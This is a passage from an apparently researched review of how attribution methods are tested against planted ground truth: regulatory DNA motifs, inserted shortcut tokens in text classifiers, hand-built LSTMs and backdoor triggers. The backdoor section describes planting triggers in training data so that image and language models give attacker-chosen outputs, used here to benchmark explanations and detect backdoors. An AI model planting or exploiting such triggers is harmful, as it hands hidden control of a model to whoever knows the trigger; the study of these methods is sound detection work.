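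This realism makes the attributions harder to check, because the label comes from a real cell and nobody knows the rule that determines it, whereas in the earlier simulations the experimenter wrote that rule. Prakash and colleagues know where the motif instances are, but not which of them matter in a given sequence.

They fine-tuned two published networks, DeepSEA Beluga and Basset, on the simulated data for each cell type, and trained a support vector machine that compares sequences by short patterns with gaps. On held-out sequences, AUROC was 0.795 to 0.845 for DeepSEA Beluga and 0.767 to 0.806 for Basset. The network in the ELF1 and SIX5 test made no errors, but these networks probably missed part of the pattern, so some recorded motifs may play no role in their predictions.

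Prakash and colleagues compared 19 attribution algorithms of six broad types: ISM, gradient-times-input, DeepLIFT, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM and GkmExplain, which works on support vector machines. For each cell type, they took the 10,000 training sequences that the DeepSEA network most confidently classified as positive. They ranked the bases in each sequence by absolute score, computed the AUPRC for separating motif bases from the rest, and averaged it over the sequences.

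### Why Grad-CAM fell behind

The method whose standing changed most was a variant of Grad-CAM from an earlier study of protein binding. It computes Grad-CAM scores at the first convolutional layer instead of the last, gives each base the average score of all the neurons whose filters cover it, and multiplies the result by the gradient at that base. In the earlier study, it did well on a simulation in which positive sequences contained a TAL1 motif at a random position among 1,000 bases. But Prakash and colleagues found that it did poorly on their data, especially with the DeepSEA network. Standard Grad-CAM and first-layer Grad-CAM without the extra gradient also did poorly.

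Much of this follows from Grad-CAM's formula. The weight αₖ is an average over all positions in the layer, so Grad-CAM gives the same weight to every firing of a filter, regardless of its position or what other filters detect nearby.

Suppose a filter has learned the first half of a long motif. In a layer with ten positions, it activates with strength 1 at position 3, where the second half follows, and at position 8, where the first half has appeared by chance. The later layers respond only to the complete motif, so the gradient is 1 at position 3 and 0 everywhere else. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all ten positions to get the filter's weight, which is 1/10, so both positions score 0.1. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient would correctly give 1 and 0. If the gradient at position 8 were −1, the weight would be 0 and the real motif would also score 0.

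Such chance matches are common when filters are short. If all four letters are equally frequent, a fragment with five fixed letters appears on average about 0.4 times in 400 bases (396/4⁵). First-layer filters are 8 bases long in DeepSEA and 19 in Basset. A 19-base motif such as CTCF fits into one Basset filter, but DeepSEA has to combine shorter matches to detect it. The meaning of a single filter activation then depends on the activations around it, and Grad-CAM discards this information.

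The TAL1 test did not reveal the problem because the core of that motif, CAGATG, has only six letters. One filter of length 8 can detect the whole core, and the network did not have to distinguish TAL1 from similar motifs. Such a filter meant the same thing almost every time it fired, so one weight per filter was enough.

The loss of position has only a limited effect on the score. A complete motif far from the centre may have little influence on the output, and Grad-CAM will assign too much importance to it. This error does not lower the AUPRC, because the list of true positions includes that motif too. Weights that cancel out and fragments outside motifs do lower the AUPRC, which may be another reason why the network with short filters was affected more.

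To test the explanation, Prakash and colleagues stayed at the first convolutional layer and replaced the average gradient with the gradient at each position:

score at p = Σₖ Aₖ(p) · ∂f/∂Aₖ(p)

For the DeepSEA network, this did far better than Grad-CAM at the same layer. For Basset, it did clearly better in three cell types, slightly better in a fourth and slightly worse in the fifth. The two calculations differ only in the averaging and in Grad-CAM's final ReLU, so this is good evidence that averaging causes most of Grad-CAM's poor performance. Later versions of Grad-CAM that compute the weights differently, but still use one per filter, should have the same weakness.

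The comparison between the two networks is weaker evidence about filter length, because they differ in many other ways. But it is consistent with systematic experiments by Koo and Eddy, who found that filter size and pooling (the step that summarises neighbouring activations) influenced how far first-layer filters learned whole motifs. Choosing a network with long filters to suit Grad-CAM would be a poor solution, because stacks of short filters tend to predict better, and the best attribution maps in this benchmark came from the more accurate DeepSEA networks.

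### DeepLIFT ahead of in silico mutagenesis

DeepLIFT tended to score highest, followed by ISM. On simpler sequences, Koo and Ploenzke had found ISM more reliable than DeepSHAP, a close relative of DeepLIFT. Prakash and colleagues were surprised that ISM scored below DeepLIFT, because ISM measures how the network responds to actual mutations. They offer two explanations.

One is saturation, which occurs when a motif instance is strong enough to survive any single mutation. Their ISM score for a base is the average drop in the logit over the three possible mutations, so every base in such an instance gets a low score although the network relies on the motif. They may have made this worse by choosing the sequences with the most confident predictions, since many of these are likely to contain more evidence than the network needs. They suggest mutating several neighbouring bases at a time.

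The other explanation is that ISM was right. The scanner reports every match to a motif, including matches that have no effect in their context. If the network has learned to ignore such a match, ISM gives it a low score and is penalized for it. A simulation with an explicit rule about context would avoid this problem but would be somewhat less realistic.

AUPRC alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations, but replacing whole motif instances could help. Han and Kim use this kind of check on networks trained on real binding sites. They replace the motif with other bases of the same composition, do the same to an unrelated region of equal length, and compare the two outputs. If replacing a whole instance lowers the output a lot but no single mutation does, ISM has missed an instance that the network uses. If replacing it has no effect, either the network does not use that instance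 or a second copy compensates for its loss.

Han and Kim's results also make the second explanation plausible, because they show that a network can make little use of a motif that is present and annotated. They compared each network with the best classifier that only counts short strings of letters. For SP1 and TBP, the two proteins whose motifs the attributions did not recover, the network's AUROC was higher by just 0.094 and 0.095, against 0.319 for CTCF. Counting short strings was nearly enough to predict SP1 and TBP binding in these data, so learning their motifs could improve the network's predictions only slightly.

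Methods that favour the centre also regain their advantage when motifs are at realistic positions. Prakash and colleagues plotted the positions of two motifs in one cell type, and both were more common near the centre in positive sequences. A baseline that scores each base by how often motifs occur at its position would show how much of a method's AUPRC comes from favouring the centre.

Two of the three authors, Shrikumar and Kundaje, created DeepLIFT with Greenside, and all three authors developed GkmExplain. They published their code, and anyone can check the formula behind their case against Grad-CAM. But ISM scored only slightly below DeepLIFT, and one of their explanations implies that ISM described the network correctly, so the order of the top two methods is still uncertain. GkmExplain's scores came close to the best ones from the less accurate Basset networks.

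### The choice of reference

A method's settings can matter as much as the choice of method. Prakash and colleagues tested DeepLIFT on the same networks with three kinds of reference: all zeros, the background frequency of each letter, and shuffled copies of the sequence that preserve neighbouring letter pairs. With shuffled copies, DeepLIFT computes scores against each copy and averages them. It consistently did better with several shuffled copies than with all zeros, the default in most software, and improved as the number of copies grew, up to about 20.

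A reference of zeros has no base at any position, and the network never sees such an input in training. It also differs from the real sequence at every position, so the method has to attribute the effect of having any DNA at all, and some of this can end up on background bases. A shuffled copy is valid DNA with nearly the same composition. It differs from the original mainly in the motifs, which are what the method is supposed to find.

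This benchmark may favour shuffled references more than real DNA would. Its backgrounds are shuffled sequences, so a shuffled reference is generated in almost the same way as the background it has to match. Real background DNA contains repeats, weak binding sites and other structure that shuffling destroys, and these would also get scores against a shuffled reference. The result is still a good reason to avoid all-zero references, but the size of the gain may differ on real DNA.

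The choice of reference also mattered more than the choice between DeepLIFT's two rules, Rescale and RevealCancel. In the 2017 simulation, which was built around a single two-motif rule involving GATA1 and TAL1, RevealCancel recovered TAL1 motifs that Rescale had missed. In the more realistic data, where many motifs contributed and the score averaged over all of them, using RevealCancel in the dense layers made little difference, with a slight gain for the Basset networks.

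Integrated gradients sometimes did worse than gradient-times-input, although its inventors designed it to fix the saturation that affects plain gradients. Using 10 or 20 steps gave almost identical results, so the number of steps did not cause the problem. Prakash and colleagues suspect the path from the baseline to the input, which runs through blends of letters that were not in the network's training data. When they recorded the logit along this path, it sometimes moved away from its final value instead of steadily approaching it.

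An invented example shows how this can distort the scores. Suppose the logit is −2 on the reference and 3 on the actual sequence. The scores must sum to 5, whatever the logit does in between. If it first falls to −6 and then climbs to 3, the integral combines a change of −4 with a change of +9. These changes may be attributed to different bases, so background positions can receive large positive or negative scores. Earlier work on RNA splicing also found that straight paths do poorly and used curved ones instead. Curved paths might help with regulatory DNA too, but the erratic logits do not prove that the path caused the lower scores.

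Using several references also multiplies the computation. With 20 shuffled copies, DeepLIFT needs 20 backward passes instead of one, and integrated gradients with 20 steps per copy needs 400 gradient computations. Both still need fewer than the 1,200 extra runs that ISM needs for a sequence of 400 bases.

### Rules that location scores miss

AUPRC for motif positions measures how well a method finds the motifs, but a method can find them all without showing how they combine. Suppose motif A activates a gene unless motif B is also present. A correct map should give B a negative score, but Prakash and colleagues ranked bases by absolute score, so a positive score of the same size would not have lowered the AUPRC. Tests on text have a similar limitation when the planted shortcut consists of several tokens.

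*Beyond Motif Localization*, a 2026 workshop paper, addresses this gap with synthetic DNA whose labels follow known grammars, which are rules about the order and spacing of motifs and the logical relations between them. It compares five attribution methods on how well they locate the motifs and on whether their scores are consistent with the rule. For the second comparison, it introduces the Grammar Satisfiability Score, which checks whether the signed attributions satisfy the grammar's Boolean logic (conditions built with "and", "or" and "not").

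Methods that located the motifs well often did poorly on the logic, both when a rule required several motifs together and when a motif's effect depended on its context. Part of the reason may be how the methods define a contribution. Integrated gradients, for instance, can give a score of zero to one of two necessary motifs, as in the earlier example of min(i₁, i₂). A low consistency score can also mean that the network has learned a different rule that fits the training data.

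The same paper reports that the attribution maps kept their structure as the networks' parameters were progressively randomised, a standard check on heatmaps. Randomising the parameters destroys what the network has learned, so a map that reflects the learned rule should lose its structure. Any structure that survives comes from the input sequence, the architecture or the attribution method itself. A good localisation score on a trained network should therefore be reported with the same method's score on a randomised one, because training can explain only the difference between them.

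### Recovering interactions between motifs

Other researchers try to extract the interactions from a network's attention layers, since attention determines how strongly each position draws on every other. *Uncovering motif interactions from convolutional-attention networks for genomics* (2021) tested this on synthetic data and found that attention in individual sequences was noisy under every design tested and suggested many interactions that had not been planted. The paper's alternative, GLIFAC, uses correlations between filter activities across the data set, and it reliably recovered motif interactions for a wide range of networks.

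*BaGGLS*, the method tested on the two halves of the REST motif, also combines evidence from many sequences, but it starts from attribution scores. *BaGGLS* trained five small convolutional networks, with an average AUROC of 0.91, applied integrated gradients and averaged the absolute scores within each motif match. It measured the interaction between two motifs by multiplying their averages. It then dropped rare terms and ranked the remaining 1,500 single motifs and pairs with a regression that pushes most coefficients towards zero.

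The correct pair was among the top 20 in 82.7 per cent of the runs, which covered 45 test sets for each network. A random ranking would put it there about 1.3 per cent of the time. The median rank of this interaction was 4, against 15 and 14 for the two halves on their own. This is a strong result for noisy scores, but the regression recovers only part of the planted rule. It identifies that the two halves belong together but has no term for their order or spacing. Because it uses absolute scores, it also can't distinguish a motif that raises the output from one that lowers it.

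The scores used in the regression could probably be better. The reference was all zeros for simplicity, which did worse than shuffled copies for DeepLIFT. Gradients were also averaged over the matched regions without correction. Majdandzic and colleagues observed that uncorrected gradient maps are noisy within motifs and directly next to them, which is where this average is taken. But even with better scores, no later analysis can recover an interaction that a network did not learn.

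*Uncovering BioLOGICAL Motifs and Syntax via Sufficient and Necessary Explanations*, a 2025 workshop paper, looks for whole motifs instead of scoring single bases. Its Motif Explainer Models search for sufficient motifs, which preserve a prediction when kept, and necessary motifs, whose removal destroys it. Together, these two properties give information about the network's rule that a single importance score per base cannot express. If the network requires both of two motifs, each is necessary but not sufficient alone, whereas if either one is enough, each is sufficient but not necessary.

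All these methods depend on what the network has learned, which simulation can test separately. In *Under which circumstances do genomic neural networks learn motifs and their interactions?* (2025), Thompson and Lehner simulated more than 1,000 sets of rules linking motifs to an outcome and trained several kinds of network on them. A single convolutional layer was enough to discover motifs, and most architectures could model both the motifs and their interactions. Reading motifs from the shallow layers and from gradients through the whole network gave different, partly overlapping sets, depending on the properties of the motifs. Networks with attention were accurate, but in some settings other architectures showed a closer link between accuracy and interpretability. They suggest using a mixture of architectures for biological discovery.

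Genomic language models, which learn from DNA sequences without labels, did much worse on a test of positional rules. *The Mechanistic Invariance Test*, a 2026 workshop paper, tested five such models on 650 sequences in eight classes, with scrambled versions as controls. The models' scores mostly followed the share of A and T in the sequence, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.96, even though the models seemed to respond to regulatory elements. Two of them, Evo2-1B and Caduceus, scored sequences higher when an element was in the wrong place than when it was in the right place. None of the five was sensitive to which DNA strand carried the element. An attribution map for these models would therefore be correct if it showed no trace of the positional rule.

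## Inserting known shortcut words and backdoor triggers into text models

The closest language counterpart to embedding motifs in DNA is inserting made-up tokens into ordinary text and letting them determine the label. A classifier still has to learn this rule from the training data, but it should do so quickly because the rule is much simpler than judging what a sentence means. A good attribution method should then give the inserted tokens the highest scores.

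Rules of this kind, called shortcuts, also arise by accident. Classifiers that judge film reviews can learn to rely on a rating such as "7 / 10" and largely ignore the rest of the text. A developer who saw this in a heatmap could fix the training data, but different methods often produce conflicting heatmaps. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows a review sentence in which one method gave the word "eastwood" the highest score and two others gave it the lowest. The paper introduces a protocol for testing which methods reliably reveal a shortcut.

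### Planting and verifying the shortcut

The experimenter begins by choosing a type of shortcut. Bastings and colleagues used three, all built from tokens that never occur in the original text:

- A single token, #0 or #1, gives away the label. "The plot #1 never recovers from its opening" has label 1 (positive), whatever the other words mean.
- A token in context counts only if another token, "contoken", appears in the same text. "A slow #0 start and a contoken moving finale" has label 0, but with #0 alone the sentence would keep its original label.
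- With an ordered pair, the label depends on which token comes first. "The #0 songs outshine the #1 jokes" has label 0, and swapping the two tokens changes it to 1.

To make a synthetic example, they sample a real text, choose a version of the shortcut at random, insert its tokens at random positions and set the label accordingly. They add enough of these examples to enlarge the dataset by 20 per cent, which should be enough for a network to learn the shortcut without getting worse at ordinary text. For the two-token shortcuts, they also insert one of the two tokens into some ordinary examples without changing the label. These examples serve the same purpose as DNA sequences that contain only one of two required motifs.

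They then trained two networks of the same architecture, one on the original data and one on the mixed data. They did this for three datasets: SST2, with film-review sentences of about 20 tokens; IMDB, with reviews about ten times as long; and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. The architectures were an LSTM, which here reads a text token by token in both directions, and BERT, a transformer that processes all tokens together.

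Real text contains other evidence about the label, so the experimenter has to check that the network relies on the shortcut. On test sets in which every example contained the shortcut, the networks trained with it reached at least 99.7 per cent accuracy, and usually 100. The networks trained on the original data got 50 per cent, which is chance, so nothing else in these texts predicted the label. On ordinary test data, learning the shortcut lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points on average.

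This is convincing for single tokens but incomplete for token in context, because every synthetic test example contains both "contoken" and one of #0 and #1. A network that ignored "contoken" would also score 100 per cent. The ordinary examples with a lone #0 or #1 discourage this during training, but only a test on such examples would show whether the network learned to use "contoken". Without that test, a method that gives "contoken" a low score may be correct.

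### Precision and mean rank

Each attribution method ranks the tokens of a text, and two measures compare the ranking with the planted shortcut. Precision at k is the share of the k highest-ranked tokens that belong to the shortcut, where k is the number of tokens in the shortcut (1 for single tokens and 2 for the other types). Mean rank is how far down the ranking one has to go, on average, to find all the shortcut tokens, so a perfect method has a mean rank of k.

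The two measures can give different results when k is 2. A method that ranks the planted tokens first and third has a precision of 0.5, and so does one that ranks them first and 150th. A developer who looks at the top few tokens would find the whole shortcut with the first method but only half of it with the second.

Each method also requires the experimenter to make choices. The gradient for a token is a vector with hundreds of components, which the experimenter has to reduce to one number, for example by taking its L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares). Integrated gradients requires a reference input. LIME, which uses no gradients, hides random subsets of the tokens, records the network's outputs and fits a linear model to them, whose coefficients serve as scores. The experimenter has to choose how many of these altered inputs to generate and what to put in place of the hidden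 tokens.

### Results for LSTM and BERT

Bastings and colleagues found these precisions on the IMDB reviews, where random scores get 0.01 or less:

| Method | LSTM, single token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, single token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Gradient-times-input | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
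| Integrated gradients, zero reference | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients, unknown-word (LSTM) or mask (BERT) reference | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| LIME, 3,000 hidden versions | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

Gradient-times-input always found the single planted token in the LSTM, on all three datasets. When the planted rule was a token in context, its precision fell to 0.76 on SST2 and 0.35 on IMDB, where its mean rank of 212 was worse than the 161 for random scores. This suggests that one of the two tokens often received a strongly negative score, which put it at the bottom of the ranking. Tests with only single tokens would have missed this failure, so perfect precision on one planted rule is weak evidence that a method will work on a slightly more complicated one.

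The L2 norm's performance depended heavily on the architecture. On BERT, its precision was at least 0.99 in seven of nine tests and 0.87 in the worst. On the LSTM, its precision was about 0.5 in all six tests with two planted tokens. In the two of those tests that used IMDB, its mean ranks were 22 and 50, so it typically ranked one planted token at the top and the other much lower. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections, which carry each layer's input forward unchanged, make its gradients less noisy.

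Averaging the gradient's components instead of taking their norm reduced precision on BERT to between 0.34 and 0.46. This is because BERT first subtracts the mean of each token's vector from its components, so adding the same number to every component doesn't change the output. The gradient's components therefore sum to zero for every token, and their average is only rounding error. Earlier work that used this average found single-token shortcuts in SST2 only 12 to 13 per cent of the time, which Bastings and colleagues attribute to the averaging.

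The reference mattered just as much for integrated gradients on BERT. In the single-token test on IMDB, precision was 0.99 with the mask token as reference, 0.59 with zeros and 0.28 with the padding token. On SST2, the padding token did best at 0.79, followed by the mask token at 0.71 and zeros at 0.29. The mask token was usually the best reference, but even with it, integrated gradients did much worse than the L2 norm in the two-token tests. A precision reported for integrated gradients therefore means little unless the reference is also reported.

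Integrated gradients gave nearly the same results with 1,000 steps as with 100. With zeros as the reference, it had the same precision on BERT as gradient-times-input, which *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes as integrated gradients with a single step.

Explaining probabilities instead of logits mattered only for integrated gradients. For the other gradient methods, it can't change the ranking of tokens in a two-class task, because converting the logit to a probability multiplies every token's gradient by the same positive number. This number varies along the path of integrated gradients, so the choice changes how much each part of the path counts. On SST2, with the mask token as the baseline, explaining probabilities lowered single-token precision from 0.71 to 0.48.

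Each network was trained only once, so small differences between methods may be due to chance. A gap as large as 0.99 against 0.5, repeated across datasets, is less likely to be. Bastings and colleagues reasonably concluded that the L2 norm is the method to use for finding simple token combinations in BERT, but they expected that other architectures and model sizes might give different results.

### Backdoor triggers as the known answer

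A backdoor trigger is a pattern that someone plants in training data so that the trained network gives a chosen output whenever the pattern appears. Attackers use triggers to control a network, but a trigger can also serve as a known answer for testing attribution methods. Most of this work concerns images. Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, planted triggers of different colours, shapes, textures, sizes and locations in 36 networks and tested seven attribution methods, only one of which uncovered the whole trigger.

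Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, developed the idea into a benchmark called BackX. It is a vision study, with no experiments on text, but its reasoning applies to text as well. They set four requirements for a faithful benchmark:

1. The network stays the same throughout the test.
2. The inputs stay similar to those it saw in training.
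3. The correct attribution is known.
4. The metric responds to changes in the scores.

Tests that blank out high-scoring pixels violate the second requirement, and tests that retrain the network on the altered images violate the first. Yang and colleagues object that Lin and colleagues used too coarse a metric and did not ensure that the trigger alone caused the change in output.

In BackX, the experimenter adds a trigger to a share of the training images, usually 10 per cent, and changes their labels to a target class. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the resulting networks assigned at least 99.3 per cent of the test images with the trigger to the target class, compared with 0.8 per cent for an ordinary network. Accuracy on clean images fell only slightly, from 94.3 per cent to about 93 per cent.

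An attribution method then scores the pixels of an image with the trigger, and the experimenter replaces the highest-scoring ones with the same pixels from the clean original:

recovered image = x̃ ⊙ (1 − S) + x ⊙ S

Here x̃ is the image with the trigger, x is the clean image, S is 1 for the selected pixels and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The experimenter can fill in the removed pixels from the clean image instead of inventing values for them. An image with half a trigger is still new to the network, so some shift in the inputs remains, as Yang and colleagues concede.

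They score the result in three ways. Trigger recall is the share of trigger pixels that the method selected. Attack success rate is the share of recovered images that the network still assigns to the target class, so lower is better. The third measure is how far the logits of the target class and the true class return to their values on the clean image. A method scores worse on this measure if the pixels it finds disrupt the target class without restoring the true one.

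Recall and attack success can disagree because recall compares the attribution scores with data-level truth, while attack success depends on how the network responds. If the network uses only part of the trigger, replacing that part is enough to switch off the backdoor. Bastings and colleagues compared scores only with data-level truth. Testing the network's response would also suit text well, since deleting an inserted word restores the original sentence exactly.

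Yang and colleagues compared nine methods on image classifiers. Methods based on gradients and on integrated gradients generally beat Grad-CAM and a related method. Plain gradients and their variants did better on CIFAR-10, while methods based on integrated gradients did better on traffic signs and were more stable overall. More visible triggers were no easier to locate.

Settings again changed the results. The gradient methods did better with absolute scores than with signed ones, and both groups located triggers better when they explained logits. For the relatives of integrated gradients, the final comparison explained logits according to the main text but probabilities according to the appendix, so the order of the top methods is less certain. The benchmark left out DeepLIFT, LIME and occlusion, so it does not test what Bastings and colleagues found for LIME.

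An attribution method can highlight a trigger only in an input that contains it, and a developer who does not know the trigger may have no such input. A method that scores well on known triggers may therefore not help someone discover an unknown one. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) made discovery the task, planted 12 triggers of three types, and found the benchmark difficult for 16 attribution tools.

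Attribution methods easily locate rare-word triggers in text. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) combined gradients with attention in a poisoned BERT-type classifier, and meaningless strings such as "tq" stood out from the ordinary words. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) checked integrated gradients on a single-word trigger and found most of the score on that word. As the drop from single tokens to pairs showed, locating a one-word trigger is a weak test of an attribution method.

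### A less extreme shortcut in GPT-2

Real shortcuts are seldom made-up tokens that always determine the label. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025) therefore planted actor names in IMDB reviews and trained GPT-2 to classify them. One name appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. In the main experiments, the shortcut appeared in about 0.3 per cent of some 25,000 training reviews, compared with the 20 per cent of extra data in the earlier protocol.

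The names strongly influenced the network's predictions but did not fully determine them. On positive reviews, accuracy fell from 84 per cent with the original actor to 54 per cent with the "bad" one. On negative reviews, it fell from 70 to 33 per cent with the "good" actor. With shortcuts in 1 per cent of the training data, the network relied almost entirely on the name and misclassified every review in which the actor was associated with the wrong label.

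To test attribution methods, Eshuijs and colleagues inserted either the bad actor's name or a random name into 1,000 positive reviews. They measured how well each method's scores for the name distinguished the two cases. Unlike precision at k, this test controls for methods that give high scores to any name. LIME and their own method, Head-based Token Attribution, both separated the planted name from random ones better than integrated gradients did.

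That method selects the attention heads that push the output towards one label and adds up what each of them takes from each token:

score of token i = Σ over selected heads (attention to i) × (label evidence the head reads at i)

Head-based Token Attribution needs only one run of the network, against 3,000 for LIME. The two had about the same AUROC, but Head-based Token Attribution left a wider gap between the average scores, which would make it easier for a developer to set a threshold. Switching off the selected heads reduced the accuracy lost to misleading names from 30 points to 6, which is good evidence that these heads are responsible for most of the shortcut's effect.

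Still, the test favoured the method, which Eshuijs and colleagues designed after studying how GPT-2 processes these same names. The method also scores the information stored at a token's position, which can differ from the influence of the token itself. For example, if a network combines information from a whole sentence at the final full stop to make its prediction, the full stop would get a high score.

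### How the older rankings stand now

Researchers have also planted triggers and fictitious facts in generative models. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) used a planted trigger to test methods that trace an output back to the training examples that caused it. Gradient-based methods did poorly. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) used fictitious facts for the same purpose. *LLM Forensics* (2026) planted triggers that make a model switch to French and scored the model's internal features. Some late-layer features got high gradient scores because they help produce French words, but changing them did not control the backdoor.

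Recent comparisons of input-token attribution methods on generative models mostly don't use a planted answer. For example, *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) and *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) remove or keep tokens and observe the output.

The most useful check on the 2021 ranking comes from Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*. They used 29,000 natural sentences in which a model has to choose between the singular and plural form of a verb, and treated the verb's subject as the correct answer. This is how often one of the two highest-scoring tokens belonged to the subject:

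| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.775 | 0.592 | 0.283 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.292 | 0.262 | 0.365 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.705 | 0.884 |
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | 0.867 | 0.690 |
| Random scores | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.241 |

AttnLRP passes the output score back through the network layer by layer and divides each neuron's share among its inputs, with special rules for attention. ALTI-Logit splits the output into each layer's contribution and traces the attention blocks' contributions back to the input tokens.

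The gradient norm is strong on BERT, as it was in the planted test, but barely better than chance on Llama-3.2-1B, a small generative model. Nobody planted the subject as the answer, so a model could use other words to choose the verb form. But AttnLRP found the subject in 88 per cent of the sentences on Llama, so Llama probably does rely on the subject and the gradient norm misses this. Llama also has residual connections, so these alone cannot explain why the gradient norm works on BERT. Gradient-times-input is weak on all three models.

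*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) also found plain gradients less faithful than AttnLRP when explaining the errors of current language models. But ALTI-Logit beat AttnLRP on GPT-2, and Arras and colleagues could not explain why the ranking of methods changes between model families.

Integrated gradients depends on its reference, and this has become more of a problem. BERT learns during pre-training to treat the mask token as a missing word, which may be why the mask token usually worked best as the reference. Models that generate text one token at a time have no trained input that means "nothing here", as *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) traces the method's poor results on such models to the start of the path, where the input is almost zero. The gradients there are so large that they dominate the sum, even though the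 model never saw such inputs in training.

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, also rank integrated gradients near the bottom on four generative models. Their figures need caution because the paper reports scores of up to 5.1, although the score as defined cannot exceed 1.

The 2021 recommendation therefore still holds for BERT, but there is no good reason to apply it to current generative models. The protocol does not depend on BERT, so developers can repeat it on other architectures. Bastings and colleagues ran all their experiments in 35 hours on a small set of AI chips. Larger models would need more compute, but a test with a few planted shortcuts requires only fine-tuning.

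## Networks whose mechanism is written by hand or compiled from a program

In all the tests described so far, researchers control the training data but the network learns its own computation, so it may use only part of the planted pattern, even at perfect accuracy. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes an image network that reached 100 per cent accuracy using only the objects planted at the edge of each picture, although there were also planted objects in the centre.

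An experimenter who sets the weights directly knows every step of the computation, because there was no training that could have found a different one. However, someone has to be able to write the network, which has mostly limited such tests to simple tasks.

### Four hand-set LSTMs

Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, chose the weights of four LSTMs by hand. These LSTMs read a string one letter at a time and keep a list of numbers, the cell state, as memory. Gates control how much of the memory the network erases, adds to and passes on. The four networks solve three tasks without error:

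- **Counting:** does a string of as and bs contain more as than bs? A single unit serves as the counter.
- **Subsequences:** does the string contain an a followed at any distance by a b, or likewise b and c, c and d, or d and c? One network uses seven counters. Another simulates a finite-state automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads.
- **Brackets:** which closing bracket has to come next? This network keeps a stack of the brackets that are still open.

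Hao tested occlusion, the plain gradient, gradient-times-input, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the older method that AttnLRP extends. Each method's heatmaps differed from the expected ones on at least one network. Only gradient-times-input and integrated gradients ever matched them fully, both on the counting task.

The counting network is small enough to check by hand. With Hao's setting u = 0.5, each a adds tanh(0.5) = 0.462 to the counter and each b subtracts the same amount. The output for "more as" is the tanh of the counter's final value. For the string aab, the counter ends at 0.462 and the output is tanh(0.462) = 0.432.

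Occlusion replaces a letter with zeros, so the counter does not change at that step. Occluding one of the a's makes both the final counter and the output 0, while occluding the b gives a final counter of 0.924 and an output of 0.728.

score of an a = 0.432 − 0 = 0.432

score of b = 0.432 − 0.728 = −0.296

The other methods give different results for the same string:

| Method | Each a | b |
|---|---|---|
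| Occlusion | 0.432 | −0.296 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.320 | −0.320 |
| Integrated gradients, zero reference | 0.432 | −0.432 |
| Plain gradient, components added up | 0 | 0 |

Hao expected a and b to receive scores of roughly equal size and opposite sign, because each a raises the counter by as much as each b lowers it. Occlusion scores do not quite fit this pattern, but the mismatch is not an error.

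The tanh at the output flattens out, so an increase in the counter from 0.462 changes the output less than an equal decrease. Removing an *a* therefore lowers the output more than removing the *b* raises it. The score differs from the expectation because it measures the change in the output, while the expectation describes the counter. Occlusion applied to the counter itself gives 0.462 for each *a* and −0.462 for *b*, exactly as expected.

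Shapley values, which average a letter's effect over all the orders in which the letters could be added, are also uneven here, at 0.409 for each a and −0.387 for b. Removing the b does not change the yes-or-no answer, since "aa" also has more a's than b's. Knowing every weight in the network is therefore not enough to determine the right score for a letter. Hao called occlusion well-behaved on this task, so the disagreement is mild, but occlusion would have done worse on a test with a strict numerical target.

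The plain gradient gives zeros for a different reason. The input represents each letter as a pair of numbers, one for a and one for b, and the gradients for the two are equal and opposite, so they add up to zero for every letter. Using the L2 norm instead of the sum would avoid the cancellation, but it would give a and b the same positive score.

LRP's failure is harder to excuse. When the opening part of a string contains equal numbers of a's and b's, the counter returns to zero, and LRP gives every letter in that part a score of zero, even though removing any one of them would shift the final count and so affect the output.

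Hao then made the gates slightly leaky, so that the counter did not return exactly to zero, and ran LRP on 1,000 strings. With one gate setting, the network classified every string correctly, and 22 per cent of the strings had such blank stretches in their heatmaps. With the gates slightly closer to fully open, the network still classified every string correctly, but the share rose to 99.8 per cent.

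### Two networks with the same answers

The two subsequence networks agree on every string, but their heatmaps look very different. To compare the methods by number, Hao took 100 random strings that contained at least one of the subsequences, and repeatedly removed the letter with the highest score until no subsequence was left. The table gives the average percentage of the string removed, so lower is better:

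| Method | Counter network | Automaton network |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| Plain gradient | 97.8 | 96.0 |
| Gradient-times-input | 65.7 | 96.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 47.5 | 94.9 |
| LRP | 64.3 | 96.0 |
| Random order | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| Best possible | 42.7 | 42.7 |

Integrated gradients came close to the optimum on the counter network but did no better than chance on the automaton network. This looks like a contradiction, because Sundararajan and colleagues designed the method to give the same scores to any two networks that compute the same function.

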